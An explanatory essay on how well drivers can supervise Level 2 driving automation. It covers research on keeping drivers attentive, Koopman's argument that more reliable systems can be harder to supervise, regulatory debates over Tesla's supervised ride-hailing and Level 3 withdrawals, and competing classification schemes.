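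### The Delft survey's six ways to keep drivers engaged

Cabrall and colleagues, most of them at Delft University of Technology, collected research on how to keep people attentive while they supervise automation and sorted its recommendations into six groups. They first reviewed what carmakers were doing in about 2017, which was mostly putting instructions in manuals and warning drivers who had already stopped paying attention. Of the seven carmakers they examined, only General Motors used a camera facing the driver. Infiniti's system seemed to have no response to inattention. Tesla's had at least five stages after the first warning, ending about 37 seconds later with the hazard lights flashing as the car slowed.

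| Approach | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Either the person drives or the car does | Follows from the problem; no comparison of crashes |
| Supervise for less time | Hand control back to the person at intervals | Better monitoring in laboratory tasks, at some cost in effort |
| Make the driver feel more involved | Person and car steer together | Better performance in simulators |
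| Train, select or reward drivers | Classes, practice, points for good driving | Fewer mode errors in some studies; crashes continued in Volvo's |
| Support the driver's understanding | Reminders and displays of what the system is doing | Reminders shorten glances; expectations are harder to change |
| Use the surroundings and the task | Tie information to what is happening on the road | Largely theory and work outside driving |

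The simplest approach is not to ask drivers to supervise automation. Cabrall and colleagues cite a study by Banks and colleagues, who saw signs of complacency and over-trust in people using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S. Banks and colleagues suggested that a person should either be driving or not be driving, and that manufacturers need not build a supervised mode just because they can. Leaving out that mode eliminates supervision errors by definition, but it also gives up any benefits of Level 2, and nobody has run a trial to compare the gain with the loss.

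Experimental support is better for shortening the time people spend supervising. In a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, operators monitored automation better after it had temporarily returned control to them. Another team tried switching control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Shorter cycles improved performance, but people had to work harder, and the researchers warned that very short cycles were disruptive. In a driving simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers controlled the car better when it handed back control on a fixed schedule than when it did so because they had been looking away. A predictable handover seems easier to cope with, but a Level 2 emergency can happen at any time.

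Driver and car can work at the same time instead of alternating. In one simulator study, the steering wheel pushed gently towards the automation's target path while the driver still had to steer. Safety improved and steering became steadier. In 2007, Norman suggested making an automated car feel loose and wobbly while it remained precise, so that its driver would take more care. The idea is ingenious, but it depends on deceiving the customer, and he offered it as a possibility rather than a tested design.

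Training has had mixed results. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors. But the drivers in Victor and colleagues' third experiment had taken a class on the limitation they later faced, and more than a quarter of them crashed. Knowing about a limitation a week after a class is evidently different from acting on it in three seconds, after the car has driven without error for half an hour. Practice with actual failures might work better than a class, although the second Volvo experiment gives some reason for doubt, since its drivers had seen the car drift out of its lane 15 minutes before they encountered the garbage bag.

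Reminders are the best-tested form of support for the driver's thinking, and they bring drivers' eyes back to the road as intended. But *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* cites research in which drivers' minds wandered during monotonous driving, even without a phone or screen to distract them. To prevent the test-track crashes, the car would have had to tell drivers that it had not detected the object, which it probably could not have done without detecting the object.

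The last group of proposals starts from the idea that people do badly when a designer separates watching from acting. In a simulated drone task, for instance, operators reported less workload when each detection led directly to a meaningful action. Critics of the SAE levels describe a similar problem at Level 2, which suggests giving drivers back some of the driving.

Cabrall and colleagues also counted how many studies recommended each approach. Around 70 percent or more recommended supporting the driver's understanding or using the surroundings, and about half recommended less supervision or more training. Fewer than 20 percent recommended changing how involved the driver feels, and fewer than 5 percent recommended avoiding supervision altogether. These figures count recommendations and don't measure whether the approaches work. The low figure for avoidance is unsurprising because the survey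 covered research on keeping supervisors attentive, and researchers who oppose having drivers supervise automation are less likely to write about how to do it.

*Adaptive automation* describes two opposite uses for a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. In one, the car drives and hands control back if the person looks away. The paper notes that the industry has roughly followed this path, despite the danger Inagaki saw in handing control to an inattentive driver. In the other, the person drives and the automation steps in when they are distracted. The driver then never has to watch a machine for rare errors. Instead, the machine monitors the driver, much as a ground proximity warning monitors a pilot. Under J3016, this feature would be only Level 0 if the automation intervened just for a moment at a time.

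## One level for lane centering and for near-complete automation, 2021 to 2026

The cars in most of those studies did little more than follow a lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. By 2026 carmakers were also selling Level 2 systems that turn at junctions and stop at red lights. The industry calls these "Level 2+", a label that SAE forbids. Koopman claims that people get worse at supervising automation as it improves, and in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* he applies this claim to these cars.

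Both kinds of car are Level 2 because the levels indicate "minimum rather than maximum system capabilities", in the words of *Automated Driving*, an early summary of J3016. Koopman points out that a car could cross the United States without a single intervention and still be Level 2, if its maker intends a person to supervise it. Yet the only Level 2 example on SAE's public chart, which PAVE distributes, is lane centering combined with adaptive cruise control.

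### What each driver has to supervise

| The driver must | In a car that holds its lane and distance | In a car that also turns and obeys signals |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Whether the car will follow the bend and slow for traffic ahead | Also whether it will stop for a sign or light, give way, and pick a safe gap |
| Notice | Drifting, worn lane markings, stationary vehicles, cars cutting in | Also signals, pedestrians, oncoming and crossing traffic, and any hint of the car's next move |
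| Correct | Steer back into the lane, or brake | Also prevent a turn, or stop one that has already begun |

The driver of the simpler car knows they have to brake at a red light because the system is not designed to, but the driver of the more capable car has to work out whether the system is about to brake.

Turning across oncoming traffic, a case Koopman discussed in *What Happens After The Industry's JohnnyCab Adventure?* (2022), is harder still. Someone driving by hand presses the accelerator only once the road is clear, and if they are unsure, they can do nothing and the car stays where it is. In an automated car, doing nothing lets the system start the turn. The supervisor can see an oncoming vehicle but cannot tell whether the system has detected it, because a car waiting for a gap looks the same as one about to pull out.

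This leaves the driver little time to react. In a hypothetical case, if the car pulls away at 2 metres per second squared and the driver brakes hard after 1.5 seconds, it will stop almost three metres further on, which is most of a lane's width. The driver could prevent this by braking before every doubtful turn, but would then be making the decision that the system is supposed to make. A screen showing which vehicles the system had detected might help, but the driver would have to look away from the traffic to read it, and it might not show whether the system had judged the other car's speed correctly.

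The driver of the simpler car faces the same doubt about a vehicle stopped in the lane ahead, but the driver of the more capable car faces many more such situations, including some where the danger comes from the side. Koopman grants that automatic merging and traffic-light detection might reduce a driver's workload. But he thinks supervising such a car is closer to testing an autonomous vehicle than to using driver assistance, and that ordinary owners have no training for it.

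### The thousandth stop sign

Koopman illustrates the effect of reliability with a hypothetical car whose maker advertises that it stops at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, drivers will be ready to brake at every sign or will switch the feature off. He finds it hard to believe that anyone will be ready to brake quickly if the car stops at 999 signs in a row and then starts to run the thousandth.

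The slowdown is in the driver's perception-response time, the time from when a person could perceive a hazard to when they start to respond. It can be a fraction of a second at best, but Koopman says it can reach tens of seconds when a situation requires thought. He expects it to lengthen when a feature the driver has learned to rely on fails.

Even a small delay could matter at a stop sign. Suppose a car travelling at 30 miles per hour normally starts braking gently 36 metres before the line and needs 13 metres for an emergency stop. The driver gets the first clear sign of trouble when the car passes the 36-metre point without slowing, and then has 23 metres, or about 1.7 seconds, before it is too late to stop at the line. That is probably enough time for a driver who is expecting the failure, but probably not for one who spends an extra second wondering whether the car is just braking late.

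Koopman also expects drivers to learn about each ability separately. If a car handles traffic lights well but often makes mistakes at stop signs, its driver will stay alert at stop signs and relax at the lights. Frequent interventions may therefore not keep a driver alert to the most important errors, if those involve something the car usually does well. Average miles between interventions would not show this.

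Nobody has tested drivers in a car that stops correctly 999 times and fails once, but Koopman's account fits the Volvo test-track experiments, in which every driver who crashed had reported high trust in the car. Most of the drivers avoided the object, though, so Koopman goes too far in not believing that any supervisor would be ready.

### Limitations and misbehaviors

Koopman divides automation failures into limitations and misbehaviors. A limitation is a predictable boundary that the driver understands and can comfortably handle. For example, if a car never tries to detect traffic lights, its driver will soon learn to brake for every red light.

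Other limitations are much harder to learn. Koopman imagines a system that can read vertical traffic lights but not horizontal ones, a distinction an ordinary driver might never think of. A warning that the car "might not detect all traffic lights" is little help because the driver still doesn't know what to look for. Some boundaries are a matter of degree, such as how thick a haze must get before it counts as fog, and Koopman wants the car itself to enforce these. He adds that a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because drivers of the car that never stops will know that stopping is their job.

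Misbehaviors are failures that an ordinary driver cannot be expected to correct, such as swerving, accelerating or braking too suddenly for the driver to counter. Koopman considers these design defects and says nobody should blame the supervisor for them. Better driver monitoring would not prevent the crashes they cause, because even a fully attentive person needs time to respond.

A failure to stop at one stop sign in a thousand is difficult to classify. The driver knows how to brake and has just enough time, but has good reason not to expect the failure. Koopman would treat any failure beyond an ordinary supervisor's reasonable ability as a design defect. By that standard, running a stop sign could be a manageable limitation in a car that misses half of them but a defect in a car that misses one in a thousand. A carmaker could object that this penalises it for improving the car, but it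 is much better placed than the driver to know how often the feature fails, and it can add monitoring or withhold the feature until failures are rarer.

### When greater reliability makes things worse

In his 2022 post, Koopman drew a graph in which net safety falls as automation becomes more reliable, because drivers become complacent. He called the graph conceptual, and it is not based on measurements. Koopman and Osyk (2019) had argued in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that a test car supervisor's ability to keep the vehicle safe varies nonlinearly with the vehicle's failure rate, and that the job can get harder as the automation matures. They thought a similar analysis might apply to highly capable cars sold to the public.

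An invented example shows when this would happen. Three cars each approach one million stop signs:

| Car | Failures by the car | Share of failures the driver misses | Uncorrected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| B | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| C | 1 | All | 1 |

Car B is 500 times as reliable as Car A but runs ten times as many stop signs. Car C runs the fewest stop signs, even though its driver is the least attentive.

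If *N* is the number of signs, *f* the share at which the car fails, and *m* the share of those failures that the driver misses, the number of uncorrected failures is:

*U* = *N* × *f* × *m*

When a maker replaces one car with a more reliable one, the number changes by this ratio:

*U*₂ / *U*₁ = (*f*₂ / *f*₁) × (*m*₂ / *m*₁)

The ratio is below 1, and the new car is safer in this respect, when the share of failures that drivers miss rises by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls (*m*₂ / *m*₁ < *f*₁ / *f*₂). Between Cars A and B, the failure rate falls by a factor of 500 but the share missed rises by a factor of 5,000. Between Cars B and C, the failure rate falls by a factor of 1,000 and the share missed rises by a factor of only 20.

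Supervision can get no worse than a driver missing every failure. Car B's driver already misses 1 in 20, so cutting the car's failures by a factor of more than 20 must reduce the number that go uncorrected, even if the driver falls asleep. Even with no supervision, a car that failed fewer than five times in a million would do better than Car A.

Supervision gets worse at each step from Car A to Car C, as Koopman says, but total harm rises and then falls because it depends on both the driver and the automation. The slogan that better automation is more dangerous accounts only for the driver's performance. It can still be true for part of a system's development, depending on the failure rates of both. Whether automation is an improvement also depends on how well people drive without it. If drivers of ordinary cars ran 20 stop signs in a million, Cars A and C would be improvements and Car B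 would be a step backwards.

A driver would struggle to tell Car B from Car C. Someone who passes ten stop signs a day would see Car B fail about once every 100 days and Car C about once in 270 years. After two months without a failure, the cars would look identical to the driver, but relying on Car B would be a serious mistake. A maker that improves its system by updating customers' cars may also have to release versions about as reliable as Car B before it can match Car C.

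The arithmetic leaves out a lot, including that some failures are much worse than others and that drivers can cause trouble by overriding a car that was right. It does show that the argument could be settled by measuring how often a system fails and how often its drivers miss the failures, or by fairly measuring the combined result. Koopman complained in 2022 that NHTSA required makers to report certain crashes but not the miles driven, so nobody could reliably calculate crash rates from public data.

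In a filing to California regulators, Tesla (2026) claimed that a driver is seven times less likely to have an accident with its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system engaged. A like-for-like comparison that confirmed anything near that figure would be strong evidence against placing Tesla's system in Car B's position. But such a comparison has to match roads, drivers and the age of the cars, and Goodall's adjustments removed most of the advantage in Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures.

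### The Level 2 loophole

A company can keep a nearly driverless system outside laws written for Levels 3 to 5 by naming a human supervisor. Koopman calls this the Level 2 loophole. He observes that a supervised Level 2 car and a Level 4 test car with a safety driver look much the same from outside, and that the legal difference depends on the maker's stated intent.

He had made an early version of the argument in *(Obsolete article) Automation Levels for Vehicle Testing* (2021), which focused mainly on Tesla's "beta" test programme for Full Self-Driving. He objected to regulating vehicles according to the maker's design intent rather than how people operate them during testing. The post included a video of a tester's car turning into oncoming traffic.

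A company that used the Level 2 label to hide a Level 4 prototype would be misapplying J3016, since SAE International classifies such a prototype as Level 4 even with a test driver supervising. The weakness is in laws that rely on the maker's stated intent, although SAE makes this easy by letting the maker assign the level.

California has become the main test case. Tesla carries paying passengers there under the name "Robotaxi". In early 2026 Tesla told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi-like services, that it did not have the permits to run autonomous ride-hailing vehicles in the state. Every ride had a safety driver in the driver's seat and used a Level 2 system. The company operates under a charter-party carrier permit, the kind limousine companies use.

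The CPUC accepts this classification. "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service," said Pat Tsen, its deputy executive director, in an interview reported by The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*. Tsen considers the person at the wheel the driver, not a safety monitor, and compared the service to an Uber driver using supervised automation. As a result, Tesla does not have to give the CPUC the data required from Waymo and Zoox, whose cars are Level 4. According to Gizmodo's *California Regulator Says Tesla's Robotaxis Are More Like a Limo*, this data includes miles travelled, passenger numbers and any stoppage longer than two minutes.

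Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep Robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025) described Tesla and Waymo as on opposite sides of a CPUC proceeding about whether to regulate Level 2 ride-hailing like autonomous ride-hailing. In its 2026 filing, Tesla agreed with Lyft that Level 2 ride-hailing should stay outside the autonomous vehicle programmes, because California law does not class Level 2 cars as autonomous. Tesla said it would accept reasonable rules for such services if the commission considered them separately. In another filing, Tesla said it gives its drivers classroom and behind-the-wheel training, audits them afterwards, and obtains passengers' consent.

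These are real safeguards, and private owners get nothing like them. Tesla's cars in California also have someone in them who can brake, and the company has openly told the regulator that the cars need drivers, so "loophole" may be an unfair name for what it is doing there. But if the drivers rarely have to intervene, they face the same difficulty as the driver of Car B, and the public has no trip data to check how often they intervene.

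California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates the testing of autonomous vehicles, relies less on the maker's declaration. Under its *Order to Adopt*, a test vehicle counts as autonomous if it can operate at Levels 3 to 5 or if its maker designed it with that goal, whether or not a person is monitoring it. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, the DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media coverage. This narrows the loophole without changing J3016, though the DMV still has to establish what a car can do or what its maker was aiming for.

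Moving the supervisor out of the car would make the question harder. Koopman describes a possible robotaxi with no driving controls and a remote supervisor who may be watching ten vehicles at once. The maker might still claim that it was Level 2, but he thinks regulators should treat it as a robotaxi regardless. In September, Roy (2026) reported in *Analysis-Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla’s Cybercab robotaxi service* that Tesla was beginning rides in a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. A passenger in that car could not perform the Level 2 driver's duties.

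### Carmakers step back from Level 3

While Level 2 systems were becoming more capable, several carmakers withdrew Level 3 features that would have relieved drivers of supervision. Stellantis shelved AutoDrive in 2025, according to S&P Global. BMW decided to drop Personal Pilot from the 2026 facelift of the 7 Series. Jacobs reported in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Mercedes-Benz had left Drive Pilot out of the refreshed S-Class.

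Drive Pilot had been of little use to most drivers. It let them stop watching the car in slow traffic jams, but in the United States it worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour, and owners paid $2,500 a year for it on top of the hardware. Mercedes replaced it with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it classifies as "Level 2++". The driver must watch the new system, which works in cities as well as on motorways. Perez, in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, adds that it can help with junctions, turns and traffic lights.

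Liability helps explain the choice. S&P Global says the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is active, whereas the driver stays responsible at Level 2. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* says more cautiously that liability "may shift" to the manufacturer. A carmaker can therefore add abilities at Level 2 without accepting the responsibility that would come with telling the driver to look away.

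Liability was one of several reasons. S&P Global also cites high costs, weak demand and slow regulatory progress. BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there was not enough demand to make Level 3 profitable. FleetPoint estimates that a Level 3 system can cost up to $1.5 billion to develop, about twice as much as Level 2. Liability and weak demand are partly connected, because a maker that will be liable has reason to restrict its system to easy conditions, which makes it less attractive to buyers.

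In SAE International's own magazine, *Level 2+* (2021) promoted enhanced Level 2 systems as a way to avoid the "cost, complexity - and uncertainty" of Level 3. Its title used a label that J3016 rules out.

S&P Global notes that other carmakers, from China to North America, have confirmed plans for Level 3, and it expects cheaper sensors and better computing to make future systems more viable. But it forecasts that Level 2+ will grow much faster from 2026 to 2030. As Level 2+ spreads, more drivers will be supervising systems that seldom require them to intervene. Mercedes told journalists that it intends to go directly to Level 4, which it does not expect to put in a production car until after 2030.

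### The reply that equal roles belong at one level

Defenders of J3016 say that all of these cars belong at Level 2 because their drivers have the same role. A writer for The Autopian, a car website, says Level 2 means only that a human has to watch the car all the time, however well it drives, and calls adding plus signs to the level "nonsensical". SAE International bans fractional levels for a similar reason, saying they would obscure the strict division of roles between the person and the system.

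This reply has a practical advantage, because someone in the driver's seat needs to know whether they may stop watching, and at Level 2 the answer is always no. If carmakers could officially call their best supervised systems Level 2.9, buyers might well conclude, as the label "Level 2++" already encourages them to, that these systems need less watching. Koopman's argument implies that such systems may instead need more help from the design to keep drivers attentive.

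MacRae and Khan (2023), two directors at S&P Global Mobility, likewise defend SAE's rule that the driver is always in charge from Level 0 to Level 2. They argue that everyone accepted this before developing or buying the technology, though they admit that things get "a bit murky" at Level 2. Koopman does not dispute that the driver has this duty, but he objects that it can be much harder for one driver to carry out than for another.

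SAE separates Levels 0, 1 and 2 by how much of the steering and speed control the system takes over. NHTSA's public chart gives the same instruction for all three, "You drive, you monitor," so two cars can be at different levels even when their drivers have the same responsibility.

A driver who switches from a car with lane centering to one that handles junctions hands over more of the work, including stopping for red lights and choosing when to turn. Under SAE's definitions, the division of roles has not changed. A buyer comparing the two cars will therefore find the same level on both, with no indication that the driver of one must guess whether it has detected an oncoming lorry. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) proposes making the ability to turn at a junction the legal dividing line.

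## Proposed replacements for the levels, 2018 to 2026

Koopman's junction rule is one of several proposals since 2018 for describing driving automation without relying on the SAE levels alone. Most of them sort cars by what the person in the driver's seat has to do. This could help drivers who don't realise they should be watching, but it may not show how hard the watching is. One way to check is to classify the same two cars under every scheme. Both cars need a driver to supervise them, but one keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead on a motorway, while the other drives almost whole trips, including turns and traffic lights.

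### Driving or riding

In 2018, researchers at MIT's AgeLab and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports drew up a scheme for car buyers. They describe six types of technology in *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* and test several names for most of them.

| Type (one of the names tested) | What the technology does | SAE level they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assistance | Intervenes for a moment, for example by braking in an emergency | 0 |
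| Driver assistance | Shares the driving with the human | 1 |
| Supervised driving | Performs all the driving tasks, but needs human supervision | 2 |
| Self-driving test vehicle | The same, with a professional supervisor | 3 |
| Part-time self-driving | All the driving in limited conditions | 4 |
| Driverless | All the driving for the whole trip | 5 |

The AgeLab group objected to J3016 partly because it treats watching the road as a job that designers can separate from steering and braking. They argued that people watch the road less well when they stop controlling the car. They also counted six jobs that Level 2 leaves to the driver, three of which exist only because of the automation: monitoring it, responding to its messages and deciding when to use it.

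The group surveyed 292 drivers in July 2018 to find out whether its names worked better than SAE's, as Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues describe in *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*. Each participant read a term with its definition and ticked which of four tasks they would still perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. They scored a point for each task they correctly ticked or left blank.

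"Supervised driving" scored about 2.6 out of 4, not significantly different from SAE's "partial driving automation". Random guessing would average 2. Of the other five new terms, two did significantly better than SAE's, two did worse and one made no clear difference.

The score also doesn't show which mistakes people made. Participants lost one point for thinking they must steer a supervised car, which is a fairly safe mistake, and the same for thinking they needn't monitor the road, which is a dangerous one. The definition may have encouraged the dangerous mistake, since it described the technology as "monitoring all road and vehicle conditions". Participants were in their early sixties on average, and the researchers recruited them through university websites, so the results may not represent drivers in general.

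Because people understood the ends of both scales best, Seppelt and colleagues proposed reducing the categories to two, "driving" and "riding". Only someone who is driving has to stay engaged. The two words are easy to remember, and every Level 2 car correctly falls under "driving". But the survey didn't test them, so their advantage is inferred from how people did with six categories.

In another survey, in 2021, J.D. Power, working with MIT researchers and PAVE, asked people to choose the best of seven definitions of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle". People who thought they knew more about the technology scored worse. Koopman objected in Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* that J3016 prohibits the term "self-driving". The standard also rules out calling a Level 4 feature "fully automated", so one of the two answers counted as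 correct was wrong. He asked what hope the average consumer had if three expert organisations could get this wrong. He wanted a scheme that people could understand from a single picture and pointed to his own, but he offered no test of whether drivers understood it.

### Koopman's modes

Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, starts from who is responsible for what. He distinguishes between driving, keeping the driving safe, and other duties such as making sure children are buckled in.

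| Mode | Who drives | Who keeps the driving safe | Who answers for driving errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Human | Human | The driver, as in an ordinary car |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Human | The driver, unless the danger was beyond a reasonable driver's ability to intervene |
| Automated | Vehicle | Vehicle | Not the human, who still handles matters such as passengers and cargo |
| Autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle | There is no human driver to blame |
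| Road testing | Vehicle | Trained safety driver | The testing organisation |

Unlike Level 2, supervised mode requires the maker to provide effective driver monitoring and a car that an ordinary driver without special training can reasonably be expected to keep safe. Koopman concludes that supervised cars should, in practice, do little more than hold their lane and speed on highways. He believes that ordinary drivers cannot safely supervise a car that can turn at junctions, and that such a car is probably a road-test vehicle.

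Koopman's scheme is the only one here that defines its categories partly by whether a person can supervise the car. However, he relies on his own judgement to decide this for all cars that make turns, and he gives no measurement a carmaker could use to show that its car, with its own monitoring, is an exception. Most Level 2 drivers in the studies of Volvos and Teslas were supervising the kind of car he allows, and some of them still failed to supervise it properly.

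His modes also put SAE's Level 3 under "supervised", because J3016 can require a Level 3 user to respond to an evident fault without a warning. But BASt, the German institute whose classes SAE had adapted, published a simpler scheme for the public in the same year. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, describe its three modes:

- In assisted driving, the driver keeps full responsibility.
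- In automated driving, the vehicle has full responsibility until it asks the driver to resume.
- In autonomous driving, the vehicle needs no driver.

A Level 3 driver would therefore be told to watch the road under Koopman's scheme and allowed to look away under BASt's. Koopman describes the minimum that J3016 guarantees, while BASt describes the driver's intended role. Both descriptions are reasonable, but drivers should not have to choose between them.

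### From modes to liability

Koopman later worked with law professor William Widen to turn the modes into law. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) use four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. They propose rules for when responsibility passes from the machine to the human, and for when a court may find that the human's negligence contributed to a crash. They argue that without such rules, a manufacturer could use the complexity of the handover to avoid liability for driving that would be negligent if a person did it.

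Their basic idea is to hold a "computer driver" to the same standard as a reasonable human driver and make the manufacturer responsible for its negligence. For supervised driving, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) singles out two rules: the car needs effective driver monitoring, and the person has to intervene when they can reasonably be expected to know that they should. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) turns the proposals into definitions that a legislature could adopt.

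Suppose a supervised car runs a stop sign after stopping at hundreds of others. Under J3016, the driver simply had a duty to stop it. Under the second rule, a court would have to ask when a reasonable person would have realised that the car wasn't going to stop, and whether there was still time to brake. This test considers how hard the car was to supervise, and is a much fairer basis for blame. But a court would only apply it after a crash, and the result may depend on expert witnesses who disagree by a second or two.

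### Level 2+ as a legal category

By 2024 Koopman had a more modest proposal, to keep the levels and add one category. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, he suggested using Level 2+ for Level 2 features that can also take the car from one road to another at an intersection or interchange. Taking an exit ramp would qualify, but changing lanes on the same road would not. He says the category includes Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot.

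He wanted legislators to regulate Level 2+ together with Level 3, because both create complacent drivers who may be slow to respond. He thought the car would have to manage the driver's attention and keep itself safe for perhaps 10 or 30 seconds while the driver re-engaged. He had been stricter in 2021, when he said a car that turned at junctions was probably unsuitable for ordinary drivers. The new proposal would allow Level 2+ cars to be sold to the public, as Level 3 cars can be.

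Anyone can check the rule by watching the car, without asking what its maker intended. But whether a car can change roads is only a rough guide to how hard it is to supervise. A car that stops at red lights and stop signs but always goes straight on would be Level 2 under the formal definition, though Koopman also mentions recognising traffic lights as a sign of Level 2+. Its driver would face the full problem of the thousandth stop sign. A car that can follow a gentle motorway exit would be Level 2+, though its driver may have an easier job.

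Grouping Level 2+ with Level 3 could also cause confusion. A state law that treats an engaged Level 3 system as the driver would need an exception for Level 2+, or it might accidentally relieve the human supervisor of responsibility.

### The British line

Britain instead wrote its law around a single boundary. In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, to review the rules for automated vehicles. Their preliminary paper distinguished technologies that help human drivers, such as cruise control, from systems that need no human driver for at least part of a journey. VENTURER (2018), a British research project, observed that industry had adopted the SAE levels but legislators were not using them for definitions.

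The two Law Commissions (2020) consulted on how to define "self-driving", and in their final report of January 2022 they recommended asking whether a vehicle is safe when nobody is monitoring it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which built on this recommendation, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally.

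Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving, so the maker's stated intention is not enough. Once a self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is generally not liable for how the vehicle drives but may have to take over when the vehicle signals them to. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car drives itself.

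This makes it clear to drivers whether they have to watch. It also removes much of the trouble with Level 3, since a vehicle that needs somebody to watch for its mistakes cannot count as self-driving. But both cars in this comparison need supervision, so both count as driver assistance. Their drivers have the same legal duty, and the self-driving test does not assess whether people can perform it. Any limits on what these systems may do have to come from other rules, such as the UN regulations on driver assistance.

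### Two cars, ten schemes

Several other schemes use the same kind of boundary. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, distinguishes assisted, automated and autonomous driving, as BASt does. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) describes two more from industry. Mobileye, which makes driving automation technology, sorts systems by whether drivers must keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The software company Zenseact uses just "supervised" and "unsupervised". Kim and colleagues suggest four modes for the public: manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation.

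| Scheme | Lane-centering car | Car that drives almost whole trips | What the driver learns about supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Level 2 | Level 2 | Supervise at all times |
| AgeLab, six types | Supervised driving, or arguably driver assistance | Supervised driving | The car needs human supervision |
| AgeLab, two types | Driving | Driving | You are still driving |
| BASt and Euro NCAP | Assisted | Assisted | You remain responsible |
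| Mobileye | Eyes-on, hands-on or hands-off | Eyes-on, hands-on or hands-off | Keep watching, and whether to hold the wheel |
| Zenseact | Supervised | Supervised | The car needs supervision |
| Koopman's modes, 2021 | Supervised | Road testing | Watch the first car; leave the second to trained test drivers |
| Level 2+ rule, 2024 | Level 2 | Level 2+ | Supervise both; the second falls under stricter rules |
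| Four public modes, 2026 | Assisted driving or supervised automation | Supervised automation | Keep watching |
| Automated Vehicles Act | Not self-driving | Not self-driving | You are the driver |

Only Koopman's two proposals clearly separate the cars. The AgeLab's six types might separate them too, because a lane-centering car does not perform "all of the driving tasks", but the researchers compared "supervised driving" with Level 2 as a whole. The four public modes might also separate them, since two of the modes apply to cars that need watching, but Kim and colleagues don't define the boundary between those two.

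"Supervised" is still a better word for the public than "Level 2" because it names the driver's duty. It would also make it harder for a carmaker to imply that its "Level 2++" car needs less watching. But drivers couldn't learn from the word whether to expect an error every ten minutes or every ten months, or how long they would have to correct it. Even Koopman's labels only sort cars into a few groups that he expects to differ in how hard they are to supervise.

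### What a measure of supervisability would contain

In their 2019 work on test cars, Koopman and Beth Osyk had already named the missing property supervisability, meaning how easily a person can stay engaged and make up for the automation's errors, even when the errors become rare and the job becomes boring. They wanted failures to be "appropriate" rather than simply infrequent. Koopman (2019) wrote that a developer should have to show that the supervisor is alert and can respond in time, that the supervisor manages the failures adequately, and that people can supervise the pattern of failures.

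Nobody has turned this into a standard measure for cars on sale, but it isn't hard to see what one would need.

**Time to intervene** should run from when an attentive driver could first tell that something was wrong to the last moment when braking or steering would still work. It should not start when the car's sensors detect a hazard, because detection helps a supervisor only if the car brakes or raises an alarm. The Uber test car in Tempe detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her, which Koopman, in *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, considers plenty of time to avoid the crash.

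**Frequency and predictability, for each kind of failure.** An overall average can be badly misleading. Take an invented car that drifts at worn lane markings 200 times in 100,000 miles and runs two stop signs over the same distance. Its drivers miss one drift in 1,000, because they have learned to expect it, but one stop-sign failure in four. With *f* now the number of failures of each kind, and *m* again the share that drivers miss, the total left uncorrected is:

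*U* = *f*₁*m*₁ + *f*₂*m*₂ = (200 × 0.001) + (2 × 0.25) = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7

Failures at stop signs make up 1 percent of the car's failures but about 70 percent of those that nobody corrects. If a maker halved the number of drifts, it would report almost twice as many miles between failures, but most of the danger would remain.

**Tested driver response.** The values of *m* have to come from tests on real people who have used the system long enough to trust it. The tests should cover the way the maker encourages people to use the car. In a 2022 essay, Koopman imagined a company whose advertisements showed drivers singing and clapping while the car steered. He said the company should have data showing that a driver could get their hands back on the wheel in time if the worst error came mid-clap.

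In his 2026 article on Level 2 safety, Koopman asks whether, when a crash follows driver inattention, the monitoring system detected the inattention and whether the car then did anything to reduce the risk. A manufacturer could test for both before any crash occurs.

The driver tests would be expensive. To be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of drivers would miss a failure, the maker would need to test about 300 drivers and find that none missed it. Volvo's experiments with a car that failed to brake used 76. Each test would also need new drivers, since a person can be surprised only once. A software update might change how often the car fails, and a more reliable version could need new tests because its drivers would trust it more.

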